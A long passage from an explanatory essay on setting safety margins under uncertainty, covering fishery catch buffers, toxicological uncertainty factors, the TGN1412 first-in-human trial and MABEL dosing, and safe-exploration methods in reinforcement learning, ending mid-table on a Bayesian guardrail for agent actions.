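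Fishery managers face pressure to narrow the buffer. The North Pacific already allows a P* (the accepted chance of overfishing) of up to 0.49, though several other councils stay at 0.40 or below. In 2025, west coast staff examined raising the ceiling from 0.45 to 0.499, which at a σ of 0.5 would shrink the buffer to about 0.1% of the limit. They noted that the scientific committee would first have to confirm that σ did not need to change in response. In April 2026, the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026) added an option for widow rockfish with an overfishing limit of 6,239 tonnes and an acceptable catch of 6,238 tonnes. This one-tonne buffer keeps P* just under the legal maximum of 0.5, but it would be the same size whether σ was 0.36 or 2.

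## First human doses of new drugs

Toxicologists, like the managers of widow rockfish, use a margin that depends little on how uncertain a particular estimate is, but theirs is very wide. When they have only animal data on a chemical, they usually divide the dose that looked safe in animals by 100. Drug developers choose the first human dose of a new drug in a similar way. In 2006, a London trial started at 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and all six volunteers who received the drug became critically ill.

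### From an animal dose to a human limit

The calculation traditionally starts from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose that toxicologists judge did not harm the animals. The NOAEL depends on which doses they tried and how many animals they used. If a dose harms 10% of animals, a group of ten has a 35% chance of showing no harm. Small studies therefore tend to give higher NOAELs, which gives laboratories an incentive to test fewer animals.

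The benchmark dose avoids this problem. Toxicologists choose a small effect, such as a 5% fall in body weight, fit a curve to the results at all doses, and read off the dose that produces that effect. They use the lower confidence limit of that dose, which tends to be lower in a smaller study. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach to the European Food Safety Authority's assessors.

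Assessors divide a dose by uncertainty factors to allow for what they don't know. The usual factor of 100 consists of a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the test animals, and another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others. Two toxicologists, Lehman and Fitzhugh, proposed 100 for food additives in 1954, and an international expert committee adopted it in 1958. Regulators only later interpreted it as 10 times 10. *A Probabilistic Framework for the Reference Dose* (Swartout, Price and colleagues, 1997) says that it began as "a nebulous fudge factor".

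Assessors now split each factor of 10 into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react. The parts are 4 and 2.5 for differences between species, and 3.16 each for differences between people. If researchers measure one of these differences, the measurement replaces the default. For example, when a chemical accumulates in the body, an assessor who works from the amount inside the body can drop the 4, which leaves a total factor of 25. Assessors add further factors for gaps in the data, such as when the only study was too short or found harm at every dose.

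### Multiplying worst cases

If each factor is a worst case, multiplying them assumes that every worst case occurs in the same chemical. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes an early proposal that treats each factor as a lognormal distribution with a median of 3.16 and a 95th percentile of 10. If the factors are independent, the 95th percentile of the product of n factors is 10^((n + √n)/2), whereas multiplying their individual 95th percentiles gives 10^n.

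| Number of factors | Fixed factors multiplied | Needed to cover 95% of chemicals | Chemicals covered by the fixed factors | Gaylor and Kodell's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 33 |
| 2 | 100 | 51 | 99% | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 232 | 99.8% | 300 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.95% | 900 |

The customary margin is about twice as strict as a 5% risk tolerance requires with two factors (a margin of 100), and ten times as strict with four. Swartout and colleagues, using a slightly different distribution, found differences of two to four times. They point out that limits based on different numbers of factors don't offer the same protection. However, the argument assumes that the factors are independent. If people in general break down a chemical slowly, and some people hardly break it down at all, the two worst cases may well occur together.

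It also depends on 10 being a true worst case. The last column comes from *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses* (Gaylor and Kodell, 2000), which used measured differences between chemicals. Its rule is meant to exceed the 95th percentile, so it errs on the high side. Gaylor and Kodell judged factors of 10 "reasonable and conservative", but by their rule a single factor of 10 is too small, two are about right, and the multiplication becomes excessive only with three or more.

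### Distributions in place of fixed factors

WHO/IPCS's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017), from an international chemical safety programme, replaces each factor with a distribution. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, explain the method, which they developed alongside that project. For a long-term animal study, the human dose is

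human dose = animal benchmark dose / (body-size factor × species factor × sensitivity factor)

Every term is uncertain, so a computer draws a random value for each, works out the human dose and repeats this millions of times. The regulator has to choose how large an effect to prevent, what share of people may still suffer it, and how confident to be. This method therefore specifies both a share and a probability, whereas the bird managers' α was only a share of birds and the server operator's was only a probability of failure.

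In the first example, a chemical makes rats lose weight. The dose that causes a 5% loss is between 5.6 and 11 mg per kg of body weight per day, with 90% confidence. For the typical person the range is 0.53 to 5.5 mg, and for the most sensitive 1% of people it is 0.031 to 1.4 mg. The regulator could set the limit at 0.031 mg per kg per day, which gives 95% confidence that no more than 1% of people would lose that much weight.

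Most of the uncertainty comes from the two steps after the animal study. By a rough calculation, a perfect rat study would narrow the final range only from 45-fold to about 42-fold. Differences between people have the widest distribution, which is based on 63 sets of human data. The dose that affects the most sensitive 1% is typically 5.7 times lower than the dose that affects the average person, but the 90% range is 2.2 to 42. A factor of 10 would cover this difference for about 73% of chemicals.

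The factor of 10 for species also has to correct for body size. Small animals tolerate more of a chemical per kilogram than large ones, and correcting for this takes a factor of about 4.4 for these rats and 10 for mice. With mice, that leaves no margin in case people are unusually sensitive to the chemical.

For the rat chemical, multiplying the 95% worst case for each step (4.4 for body size, 3.1 for species and 42 for people) gives a factor of about 570 and a limit of about 0.01 mg, which is three times as strict as the combined distribution requires. The customary factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.056 mg, which is too lenient by a factor of 1.8. At that dose, there is about a 10% chance that more than 1% of people would lose 5% of their weight, twice the chance allowed when using the combined distribution. Multiplying worst cases makes the limit too strict, but the traditional factors of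 ten are smaller than the true worst cases, so the two errors partly cancel out.

Defenders of fixed factors have a fairly good case. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (2026) applied both methods to HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical, and the results were 0.001 mg with fixed factors and 0.0005 mg with distributions. A twofold difference is small when the dose itself is uncertain by a factor of 45. Anyone can check a division by 100, and a company can't lower the factor by arguing over the shape of a distribution. If people's exposure is far below the limit, more precision wouldn't change the decision.

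Critics mainly complain that nobody knows how much protection the fixed factors provide. Chiu (2020) describes them as "assumed to be conservative, but unclear by how much". Nor can the factors be used to estimate how many people would be harmed at twice the limit, which a regulator needs to know when reducing exposure is expensive. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment*, a 2023 review, objects to assuming that a factor of 10 is enough to protect everyone from every chemical. Bennekou and colleagues keep the factor of 100 for now because so many countries use it, but recommend that an international group re-examine it and that the authority look into probabilistic methods. The US Environmental Protection Agency has not formally adopted probabilistic methods either.

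Distributions seem the better choice where exposure is close to the limit, and fixed factors are adequate elsewhere. But both methods assume that the chemical has roughly the same effects in people as in the animals tested. Chiu and Slob state this assumption but don't assign it a probability.

### The TGN1412 trial

The German company TeGenero was developing the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. TGN1412 bound to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and activated the cells without the signal they normally need from the T-cell receptor. In animals, it mainly made regulatory T cells multiply, which restrain the immune system.

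*TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kg a week for four weeks. Sims reconstructs how the first human dose was calculated from there in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*. Adjusted for body surface area, the monkeys' dose is equivalent to 16 mg per kg in a person. US guidance called for a safety factor of at least 10, which would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 mg per kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg per kg, which was very cautious by the usual standard. It was 1/500 of the monkeys' dose and 1/160 of its human equivalent.

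On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men received infusions 10 minutes apart at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital. Six got the trial drug and two got a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who took over their care, describes what followed. Severe headaches began after 50 to 90 minutes, and within five hours all six men given the drug had low blood pressure. Their immune systems had released large amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with failing kidneys and damaged lungs. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of them had tissue death in his fingers and all his toes.

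Investigators found no contamination and no error in the dosing. The volunteers had received the intended drug at the intended dose.

### Why the monkeys were unharmed

*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, a 2008 study, reported the sequence of the CD28 receptor in 25 monkeys. The part outside the cell was identical to the human version, and TGN1412 bound to both similarly. These results ruled out an early theory that the antibody bound less tightly to monkey CD28. Yet the monkeys' T cells didn't show the calcium signal that marks activation.

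*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* summarises a more convincing explanation from 2010. Human effector memory T cells, left over from past infections, carry CD28 and release inflammatory cytokines when activated. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the same type of cell in the monkeys lacks CD28, so it could not respond to the drug and cause the illness seen in the volunteers. This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land* (2024) argues that the other end of the antibody, which attaches to different immune cells, also played an underrated part.

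The monkeys' 50 mg per kg therefore did not measure the harm threshold for this reaction. Testing a thousand more monkeys would have made the NOAEL more precise but no more relevant. TeGenero had checked that monkeys were a suitable species mainly by how well the antibody bound to their cells, but binding was a poor proxy for how the cells would respond.

The probabilistic method would have failed as well. Under Chiu and Slob's distribution for differences between species, the chance that a typical person is over 160 times as sensitive as the test animal, after adjusting for size, is less than one in a trillion. That distribution comes from ordinary chemicals, so nobody should have applied it to an antibody, but the calculation shows that a precise-looking tail probability is of little use when the model is wrong.

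The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) notes that, four months before the trial, the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that most antibodies are so specific to their human target that they have little effect in test animals. An immunologist also wrote to the ethics committee, on TeGenero's notepaper, that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but that nobody could completely exclude it.

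### Starting from the lowest active dose

The remedy is to start from the other end of the dose range. Developers estimate the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in people, harmful or not. They base it on tests with human cells and on how much of the drug's target a dose would occupy:

share of receptors occupied = C / (C + K)

C is the concentration of unbound drug in the blood, and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, which Sims puts at 1.88 nanomoles per litre. Applying the formula to each dose, with an allowance for drug already bound, shows what TeGenero's margin had achieved:

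| Dose (mg per kg) | Where it comes from | CD28 receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Human equivalent of the monkeys' dose | 99.9% |
| 1.6 | After the customary factor of 10 | 99% |
| 0.1 | Dose the volunteers received | 90% |
| 0.003 | Lowest active concentration in human cells | 17% |
| 0.001 | Sims's recommended first dose | 6% |

The official inquiry into the trial calculated that the volunteers' dose occupied 86 to 91% of the receptors, according to *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy*. The monkeys' dose was far more than enough to saturate the receptors, so dividing it by 160 reduced binding by only a tenth and left a very narrow safety margin in terms of the drug's effect.

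Sims's 0.001 mg per kg is 100 times lower than the actual first dose and 50,000 times lower than the monkeys' dose. Deriving it from the human equivalent of 16 mg per kg would have taken an uncertainty factor of 16,000, more than four factors of 10 multiplied together. Nobody would have chosen such a factor without a specific reason to doubt that the monkey results applied to humans, and in that case it would have made more sense to stop basing the dose on them.

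The estimate of 0.001 mg per kg is uncertain. The cell test used the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, and nobody knew how the two compared in strength. Sims also stresses that there is no simple algorithm for a MABEL. Developers have to decide which cells to test and how small an effect counts. Starting very low also means more dose increases, since it takes seven doublings to get from 0.001 to 0.1 mg per kg. In a cancer trial, patients in the early groups may receive too little of the drug to benefit.

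*Translational PK/PD and the first-in-human dose selection of a PD1/IL15* (2024) notes that US and European regulators now recommend a MABEL-based start for highly active immune drugs. Developers can also calculate the starting dose from both the MABEL and the animal NOAEL. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* (2022) reports that, for a cancer drug, the MABEL was 4.9 nanograms per kg and the NOAEL with a safety factor of 10 gave 3.2. The developers started at 3. For TGN1412, the same methods would have given 0.001 mg per kg from the MABEL and 1.6 from the NOAEL. That 1,600-fold difference would have been a better guide to the uncertainty than anything within either calculation, as with rival stock assessments.

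### One volunteer at a time

Even a MABEL can be wrong, so the inquiry also recommended a protection that doesn't depend on the dose. In trials of this type, one person should receive the drug first, and nobody else should receive it until any reaction has had time to develop (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*).

In London, the first infusion began at 8:00 and the sixth man to get the drug received it at 9:00. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so nearly all six had received the drug before any of them could have felt ill. All six had back pain within 95 minutes. A two-hour gap after the first infusion would probably have spared five of them, if the staff had recognised the first man's symptoms as a reason to stop.

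Staggering doses works best against an error that affects everyone. If there is a 1% chance that a drug harms every person who takes it, dosing six people together harms 0.06 people on average, while dosing them one at a time and stopping at the first reaction harms 0.01. If each person instead has a separate 1% chance of a bad reaction, stopping at the first reaction only lowers the average from 0.06 to 0.059. A wrong assumption about how a drug works is an error that affects everyone, and it is the kind that the usual safety factors are least able to cover.

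The interval between one volunteer's dose and the next has to be longer than the time it takes to get results that would show harm. One cytokine in the volunteers' blood had risen from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre within an hour, but under the protocol samples went to an outside laboratory, and the results weren't available while the men were deteriorating. The Royal Statistical Society recommends that every protocol include a justification for the interval and state how long safety results will take.

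Sims suggests staggering the dose within each person as well, for example by giving 10% on the first day, 30% on the second and 60% on the third. For TGN1412, the first 10% would have occupied about 44% of the receptors, so a lower starting dose would still have been needed. Waiting a day between volunteers would have added about a week to the trial, but it would not reveal a harm that takes months to appear.

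## Learning a safety constraint without breaking it

Drug developers may raise a dose in small steps to try to find where harm begins without reaching it. An AI agent can approach an unknown limit in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually shifts towards those that bring higher rewards. Without further precautions, it learns that an action is harmful by taking it. Safe exploration is the study of how to stay within a limit during learning as well as afterwards.

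### Reward under a cost limit

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write J_r(π) for the total reward that policy π is expected to earn on a task, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost, where cost is a numerical measure of harm. The constrained decision problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The designer usually sets the limit d. For the server from the first section, d might be an average response time of 1 second, and the agent has to learn which request rate produces it.

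Many algorithms penalize unsafe behavior, raising the penalty while the policy is over the safety limit and lowering it while the policy is under. The policy ends up near the limit but may cross it many times on the way. Those crossings do damage on a live server, though not in a simulator.

The usual device for safe exploration is to allow an action only if

estimated cost + β × σ ≤ d

where σ is the standard deviation of the cost estimate and β is a multiplier. The left-hand side is a pessimistic estimate, pushed towards the bad end of what the data allow. With β = 1.645 and bell-shaped uncertainty, this is the quantile rule at a 5% risk tolerance, applied to the cost of an action instead of to T. The difference is that the agent's own actions now produce data, which shrink σ and so widen the range of permitted actions.

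### One step of learning

Suppose the agent knows from earlier use that the server responds in 0.3 seconds at 20 requests per second. For rates it has never tried, it starts from a guess of 0.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.4. It also assumes that similar rates give similar response times, with a correlation of exp(−gap² / 800), which is 0.88 for rates 10 requests per second apart and 0.14 for rates 40 apart.

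These assumptions define a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a σ at every rate. If k is the correlation between a given rate and 20, and measurement noise is negligible, then

estimate = 0.6 − 0.3 × k

σ = 0.4 × √(1 − k²)

With β = 2, the highest permitted rate is 38. The agent tries it and measures 0.4 seconds, exactly as estimated. The estimates for other rates therefore stay where they were, but σ falls:

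| Requests per second | Estimate (seconds) | σ before | Estimate + 2σ before | σ after | Estimate + 2σ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 53 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1.30 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.31 | 1.18 |

The agent may now send up to 53 requests per second, although nothing it learned suggested that the server was faster than expected. If it had measured a response time of 0.8 seconds at 38 requests per second, the highest permitted rate would have risen only to 42.

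The calculation relies heavily on the assumed correlation. If response times can change over half the distance, the first measurement supports only 29 requests per second, and the agent should not have tried 38. The agent can't determine from one measurement which assumption is right. A smooth model fits real queues poorly because waits climb steeply as the load nears capacity.

A β of 2 is also too small for a formal guarantee, because the bound has to hold for every action at every moment of training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula, which for a single estimated quantity is

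β = B + √(2 × (γ + 1 + ln(1/α)))

B bounds how far the truth can be from the starting guess, γ measures how much the agent could have learned from the data, and α is the chance that the bound ever fails. With B = 1, γ = 3 and α = 5%, β is about 4.7. In the example, the first measurement would then permit only 27 requests per second. Tightening α to 0.1% raises β only to 5.7, so most of the extra caution comes from how broad the guarantee is rather than how strict the tolerance is.

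SafeOpt, an early method of this kind from 2015, starts from an input known to be safe and tries inputs that might either be best or enlarge the safe set, meaning the set of inputs known to be safe. *Better safe than sorry* (2016) gave people a similar task. Participants stayed close to the starting input and showed no tendency to expand the safe set. An algorithm can also fail to expand it by always picking the permitted action that looks best, so most methods make the algorithm explore deliberately.

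### What the guarantee rests on

An agent usually takes many actions in a row, and the harm they cause depends on how its surroundings respond to each. Vignola and colleagues model those responses with a Gaussian process. Infinitely many models are consistent with the data, so the agent can't check that a policy is safe under every one. Their algorithm instead draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy's expected harm to stay below d − Δ in all of them, where d is the limit on expected harm. The extra margin Δ allows for the difference between the real system and the closest sampled model.

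They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most d. The proof assumes bell-shaped noise and a starting model whose error is at most a known bound B. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe by some margin under every model within that bound, because otherwise the agent could not take its first action.

The weak point is B, which someone has to supply. If the true error is larger than B, β is too small and the guarantee no longer holds. The value of σ would not reveal this, just as the stated errors of stock assessments did not reveal wrong assumptions.

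B also determines how many models the agent has to draw. By their formula, a system with four state variables, a B of 2 and a 5% chance of failure needs about 490,000 models (with the term for how closely a sample must match set to 1). With a B of 3, it needs about 11 billion. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice. That is probably true, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that uses fewer than the formula requires.

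Their tests are better evidence for the method than for the theorem. In two simulated balancing tasks, the agent always stayed within the limit, while an agent that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both. They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. The car started with recorded driving data, improved on its first policy and stayed safe in all three runs. This version used a set of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

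Even when every assumption holds, the agent finds only the best policy it can reach through safe intermediate steps. Suppose a server slows down between 60 and 80 requests per second, and at 90 it switches on a second machine. An agent that starts at 20 will never learn that 90 is safe.

### Starting with little room

A safe starting policy may be only just safe. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, work out how much this slows learning. Their agent knows one safe policy and an upper bound on its cost. When it wants to try a new policy that might be too costly, it tosses a weighted coin and uses the old policy with probability

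(w − d) / (w − b)

where w is the pessimistic cost of the new policy and b is the cost of the old one. With a limit of 10, an old policy that costs 9 and a new one that might cost 14, the agent has to use the old policy 80% of the time. If the old policy costs 5, the figure is 44%. The agent with more room can try the new policy nearly three times as often, so it learns faster.

Zuo and Stradi measure the price as regret, the loss an agent accumulates beyond that of the best safe policy in hindsight. Call the margin of the starting policy s and the largest margin that any policy could achieve ρ, which the agent doesn't know. If the agent keeps relying on its starting policy, their bound on regret over N rounds grows like √N / s. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with more room and then uses that as its fallback, which changes the bound to

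√N / ρ + 1 / (s × ρ)

The search uses an optimistic estimate of ρ and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the best policy found so far, and stops when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one. With a million rounds, s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, and ignoring constants, the bound falls from 100,000 to 2,200. Halving s doubles the original bound but raises the new one only to 2,400. The paper also proves that no algorithm that stays safe throughout can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, so a thin starting margin always hurts performance to some extent.

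The advice to look for room under the limit before seeking reward seems sound well beyond this setting. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only the expected cost before the coin toss. In the example, the agent has a 20% chance of running a policy that may cost 14, above the limit of 10. That may be tolerable for a harm like a slow response, but not for one like a deleted database.

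*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the agent knows less at the start. If it knows a policy that is safe with room to spare, but not that policy's cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid breaking the limit. If it knows neither, it has to break the limit while it looks for a safe policy. The total violation is then above zero but stays below a constant however long training lasts.

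### Average cost and actual cost

A limit on expected cost allows bad outcomes as long as good ones balance them. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) instead limits the actual cost each time. In its setting, an agent chooses a dose between 0 and 1, and a higher dose increases both the average cost and the random variation around it.

Suppose the average cost at full dose is 0.4, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the limit is 0.5. A rule about expected cost permits the full dose, which would exceed the limit 31% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. For a 5% tolerance, their rule adds 0.2 × √(2 × ln 20), or 0.49, to the average cost and permits a dose of 0.5 / 0.89 = 0.56. If the agent is also unsure of the average by 0.2, the permitted dose falls to 0.46. More data can raise the dose from 0.46 to 0.56 but no further, because data doesn't reduce the noise.

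In their simulations, the rule led to violations in 0.02% of rounds, against 13 to 24% for an algorithm that limited only the expected cost. The rule doesn't need a known safe policy, because a dose of zero has zero cost in their model. That assumption suits a drug better than it suits an agent whose refusal can do damage, as the Wikidata throttle did. The rule also assumes we know how cost rises with dose and how large the noise can be. For TGN1412, a cost curve based on the monkey data would have been badly wrong.

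### Limits that people judge

For a language model, the cost often exists only as people's opinion of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add the requirement that average harmlessness stays above a set level throughout training. The constraint margin is the distance above that level, and their algorithm estimates it from yes-or-no judgements. It then maximises

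helpfulness + η × log(constraint margin)

with one logarithm for each constraint. The pull away from the limit is proportional to 1 / margin, so it is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.01 as at 0.1. The algorithm uses the lower end of the confidence range for the margin, which strengthens the pull when judgements are few. It also restricts each update so that no margin can lose more than half its value.

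Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no margin ever falls below c × η. For the slightly altered models that the algorithm tries out to see which changes help, the bound is half that. The proof assumes that the starting model meets every limit by a known margin and that judgements depend on harmlessness through a known curve. It also assumes that, whenever the model is near some of its limits, a change exists that moves it away from all of those limits at once.

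The floor is very low. By the paper's formula, c is at most 0.083 with one constraint and about 0.00001 with three. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model will stay within the limit, but not by a useful margin.

In the experiments, the safe method did better than the floor suggests. On a small artificial problem with three constraints, its smallest margin was about 0.05, while a standard penalty method broke a constraint in two-thirds of its training steps. The second experiment trained a language model with 3 billion parameters by adjusting only eight numbers. The safe method's margin never fell below 0.025, and the model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. The penalty method reached 2.94 but broke the constraint in 43.5% of steps. The safe method's gain in helpfulness was therefore over a third smaller than the penalty method's.

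A program, not people, generated the judgements from a scoring model. It used the same curve that the algorithm assumed, so the test could not expose a wrong assumption about how people judge. At the reported settings, a full run of 300 steps uses more than 150 million judgements. In theory, halving the acceptable shortfall in helpfulness multiplies the number needed by about 256. The margin accounts for much of the number needed, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it.

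### Inferring the limit from preferences

In the cases so far, someone has defined at least the cost or the limit. Often nobody has defined either, and the agent needs a learned constraint, which it estimates from human judgements or examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) infers both the cost and the limit from people's labels of which of two recorded attempts at a task is safer and whether each attempt is safe.

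The standard method assumes that the probability of preferring one attempt to another depends on the difference between their costs. It learns the order of the attempts well but can get the size of the costs wrong. For example, costs of 1, 2 and 3 have the same order as costs of 1, 2 and 30, but their averages are 2 and 11. This matters because a limit on expected cost depends on the average. In many tasks, a few attempts are far worse than the rest. A robot that hits one obstacle, for instance, is likely to hit another. Li and colleagues found that the standard method underestimates such costs.

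Their remedy is a dead zone. The standard method trains the cost model to put unsafe attempts above zero, which stands for the limit, whereas theirs trains it to put them above a higher value. This stretches out the costs of the bad attempts. The table gives the true average cost of the trained policies on three simulated robot tasks:

| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | Standard preference model | With a dead zone | Safe-or-unsafe cost model |
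|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

The policies trained with the standard model were within the limit by that model's estimate, but actually exceeded it by 20 to 35%. The last column comes from an earlier method that learns only whether each step is safe or unsafe. That method overestimated the cost so much that the robot earned a reward of only 5.8 on the Goal task, compared with 23.4 with the dead zone.

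The dead zone acts as a safety margin inside the cost model. A width of 0.1 was too small to help much, 1 worked best, and 2 made the robots too cautious. Li and colleagues could compare these widths because they knew the true costs, which a real operator would not. During training, they adjust the width so that the share of attempts the model predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. This check is sensible, but it needs fresh labels and assumes they are correct. Li and colleagues prove that training settles on a policy, but not that the robot stays within the limit before then.

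### Why safe demonstrations are not enough

An agent can also learn from recordings of people doing the task safely, but a safe demonstration gives only a lower bound on the harm threshold T. If an operator has always sent 44 requests per second without trouble, T could be 45 or 450.

In the lognormal example from the first section, a 5% tolerance and σ = 0.5 permitted 44 requests per second. A safe demonstration at that rate rules out lower thresholds but leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so the permitted rate rises only to 52. Further safe demonstrations at 44 add nothing if the threshold is fixed, whereas a single one at 90 would raise the permitted rate to 93. To learn where harm begins, the agent needs demonstrations close to the limit, or examples that went over it.

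An agent can learn more from demonstrations if it can assume that the person was trying to earn as much reward as possible. A driver in a hurry who always slows down at the same corner probably has a reason. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this idea to look for the smallest set of constraints that would explain why experts pass up reward. But an expert may have passed up reward because they were too careful or lacked skill, and different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

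In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 human demonstrations on each of four simulated driving and navigation tasks. None of the demonstrations contained any measured harm. The method treats unfamiliarity as a proxy for danger. A classifier estimates how closely each situation resembles the recorded ones, and the agent receives a penalty when the resemblance is weak. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar situation more highly than a comparable recorded action.

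The trained agents were still far from safe. On one navigation task, their average cost was 34, compared with 49 for an agent with no constraint, and their reward was 5, compared with 27. Two earlier methods that infer constraints had costs of about 63 on that task, higher than with no constraint. On a task where the agent only had to stay inside a boundary, one of those earlier methods cut the cost from 392 to 5. Inference seems to work when the constraint is simple, but on the busier tasks the agents did not learn from 40 careful recordings which unfamiliar situations were dangerous.

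### When caution hides the limit

An estimate can also be too pessimistic to learn from. Many agents use a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how much harm will follow from an action, and improve by shifting towards actions with lower estimates. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trained the critic to overestimate the probability of failure by raising its estimates for the actions the current policy favours.

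Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that this tends to flatten the estimates. If three actions have true costs of 1, 3 and 9 but the critic estimates 9.0, 9.2 and 9.5, all three look dangerous and the agent has little reason to prefer the safe one. On a navigation task, they compared how the critic's estimates and the true cost changed from place to place. The error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one.

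The critic raises its cost estimate for an action more when the data determine that estimate poorly, and doubles the increase if the predicted cost is above average. After each update, the method also fills in costs for the least certain actions from the nearest actions with confident estimates. This reduced the error to 0.10. Filling in costs seems risky near a sharp threshold, though, because interpolating between two safe neighbours will always give a safe estimate, even if the action between them is unsafe.

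The table gives the average cost and reward on six simulated tasks, with the figure that appears to be the cost limit for each:

| Task | Limit | Cost, conservative critic | Cost, new critic | Reward, conservative critic | Reward, new critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 6.56 | 6.55 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 8.65 | 8.84 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.57 | 6.01 | 5.48 | 6.38 |
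| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 6.49 | 6.32 | 6.45 | 7.69 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 3.91 | 3.20 | −1.53 | 3.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 4.13 | 3.76 |

The new critic had the lower cost on five of the six tasks, although several differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. The paper's headline figure, about 40% fewer safety violations, compares the new critic with an agent that had no constraint. Agents still exceeded the cost limit on four tasks with the new critic and on five with the conservative one, so deliberately overestimating the cost did not keep them within the limit.

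Li and colleagues dealt with the same flattening in their preference method by rewarding the cost model for giving varied estimates. On the Goal task, this raised the final reward from 20.7 to 23.4 at about the same cost. When they made that incentive ten times stronger, training became unstable, the reward fell to 6.5 and the average cost rose above the limit.

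## A guardrail that heeds the most pessimistic plausible theory

A conservative critic overestimates harm within a single model of the world. That may not be enough if the model itself is wrong, as it was when TeGenero assumed people would react to its drug as monkeys had. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping many models and acting on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. A separate system, the guardrail, estimates the chance of harm from each action the agent suggests and blocks the action if that chance exceeds the risk tolerance.

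They compare this to a committee in which every member has a theory that fits the data and one member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could go against the member who is right. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it can't understate the danger. But a large committee will nearly always include somebody who expects disaster, so the guardrail needs a rule for which theories to ignore.

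### Three theories about a folder

A theory here is an account of the world that assigns a probability to everything the system might observe, and to harm from each action. Each theory starts with a prior, which is its weight before the data come in. The guardrail multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory assigned to what actually happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new weights are the posteriors.

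Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of old files. The guardrail starts with three theories about the folder and then receives data showing that no program has opened the files for a year.

| Theory | Prior | Chance of a year unopened | Posterior | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover copies | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
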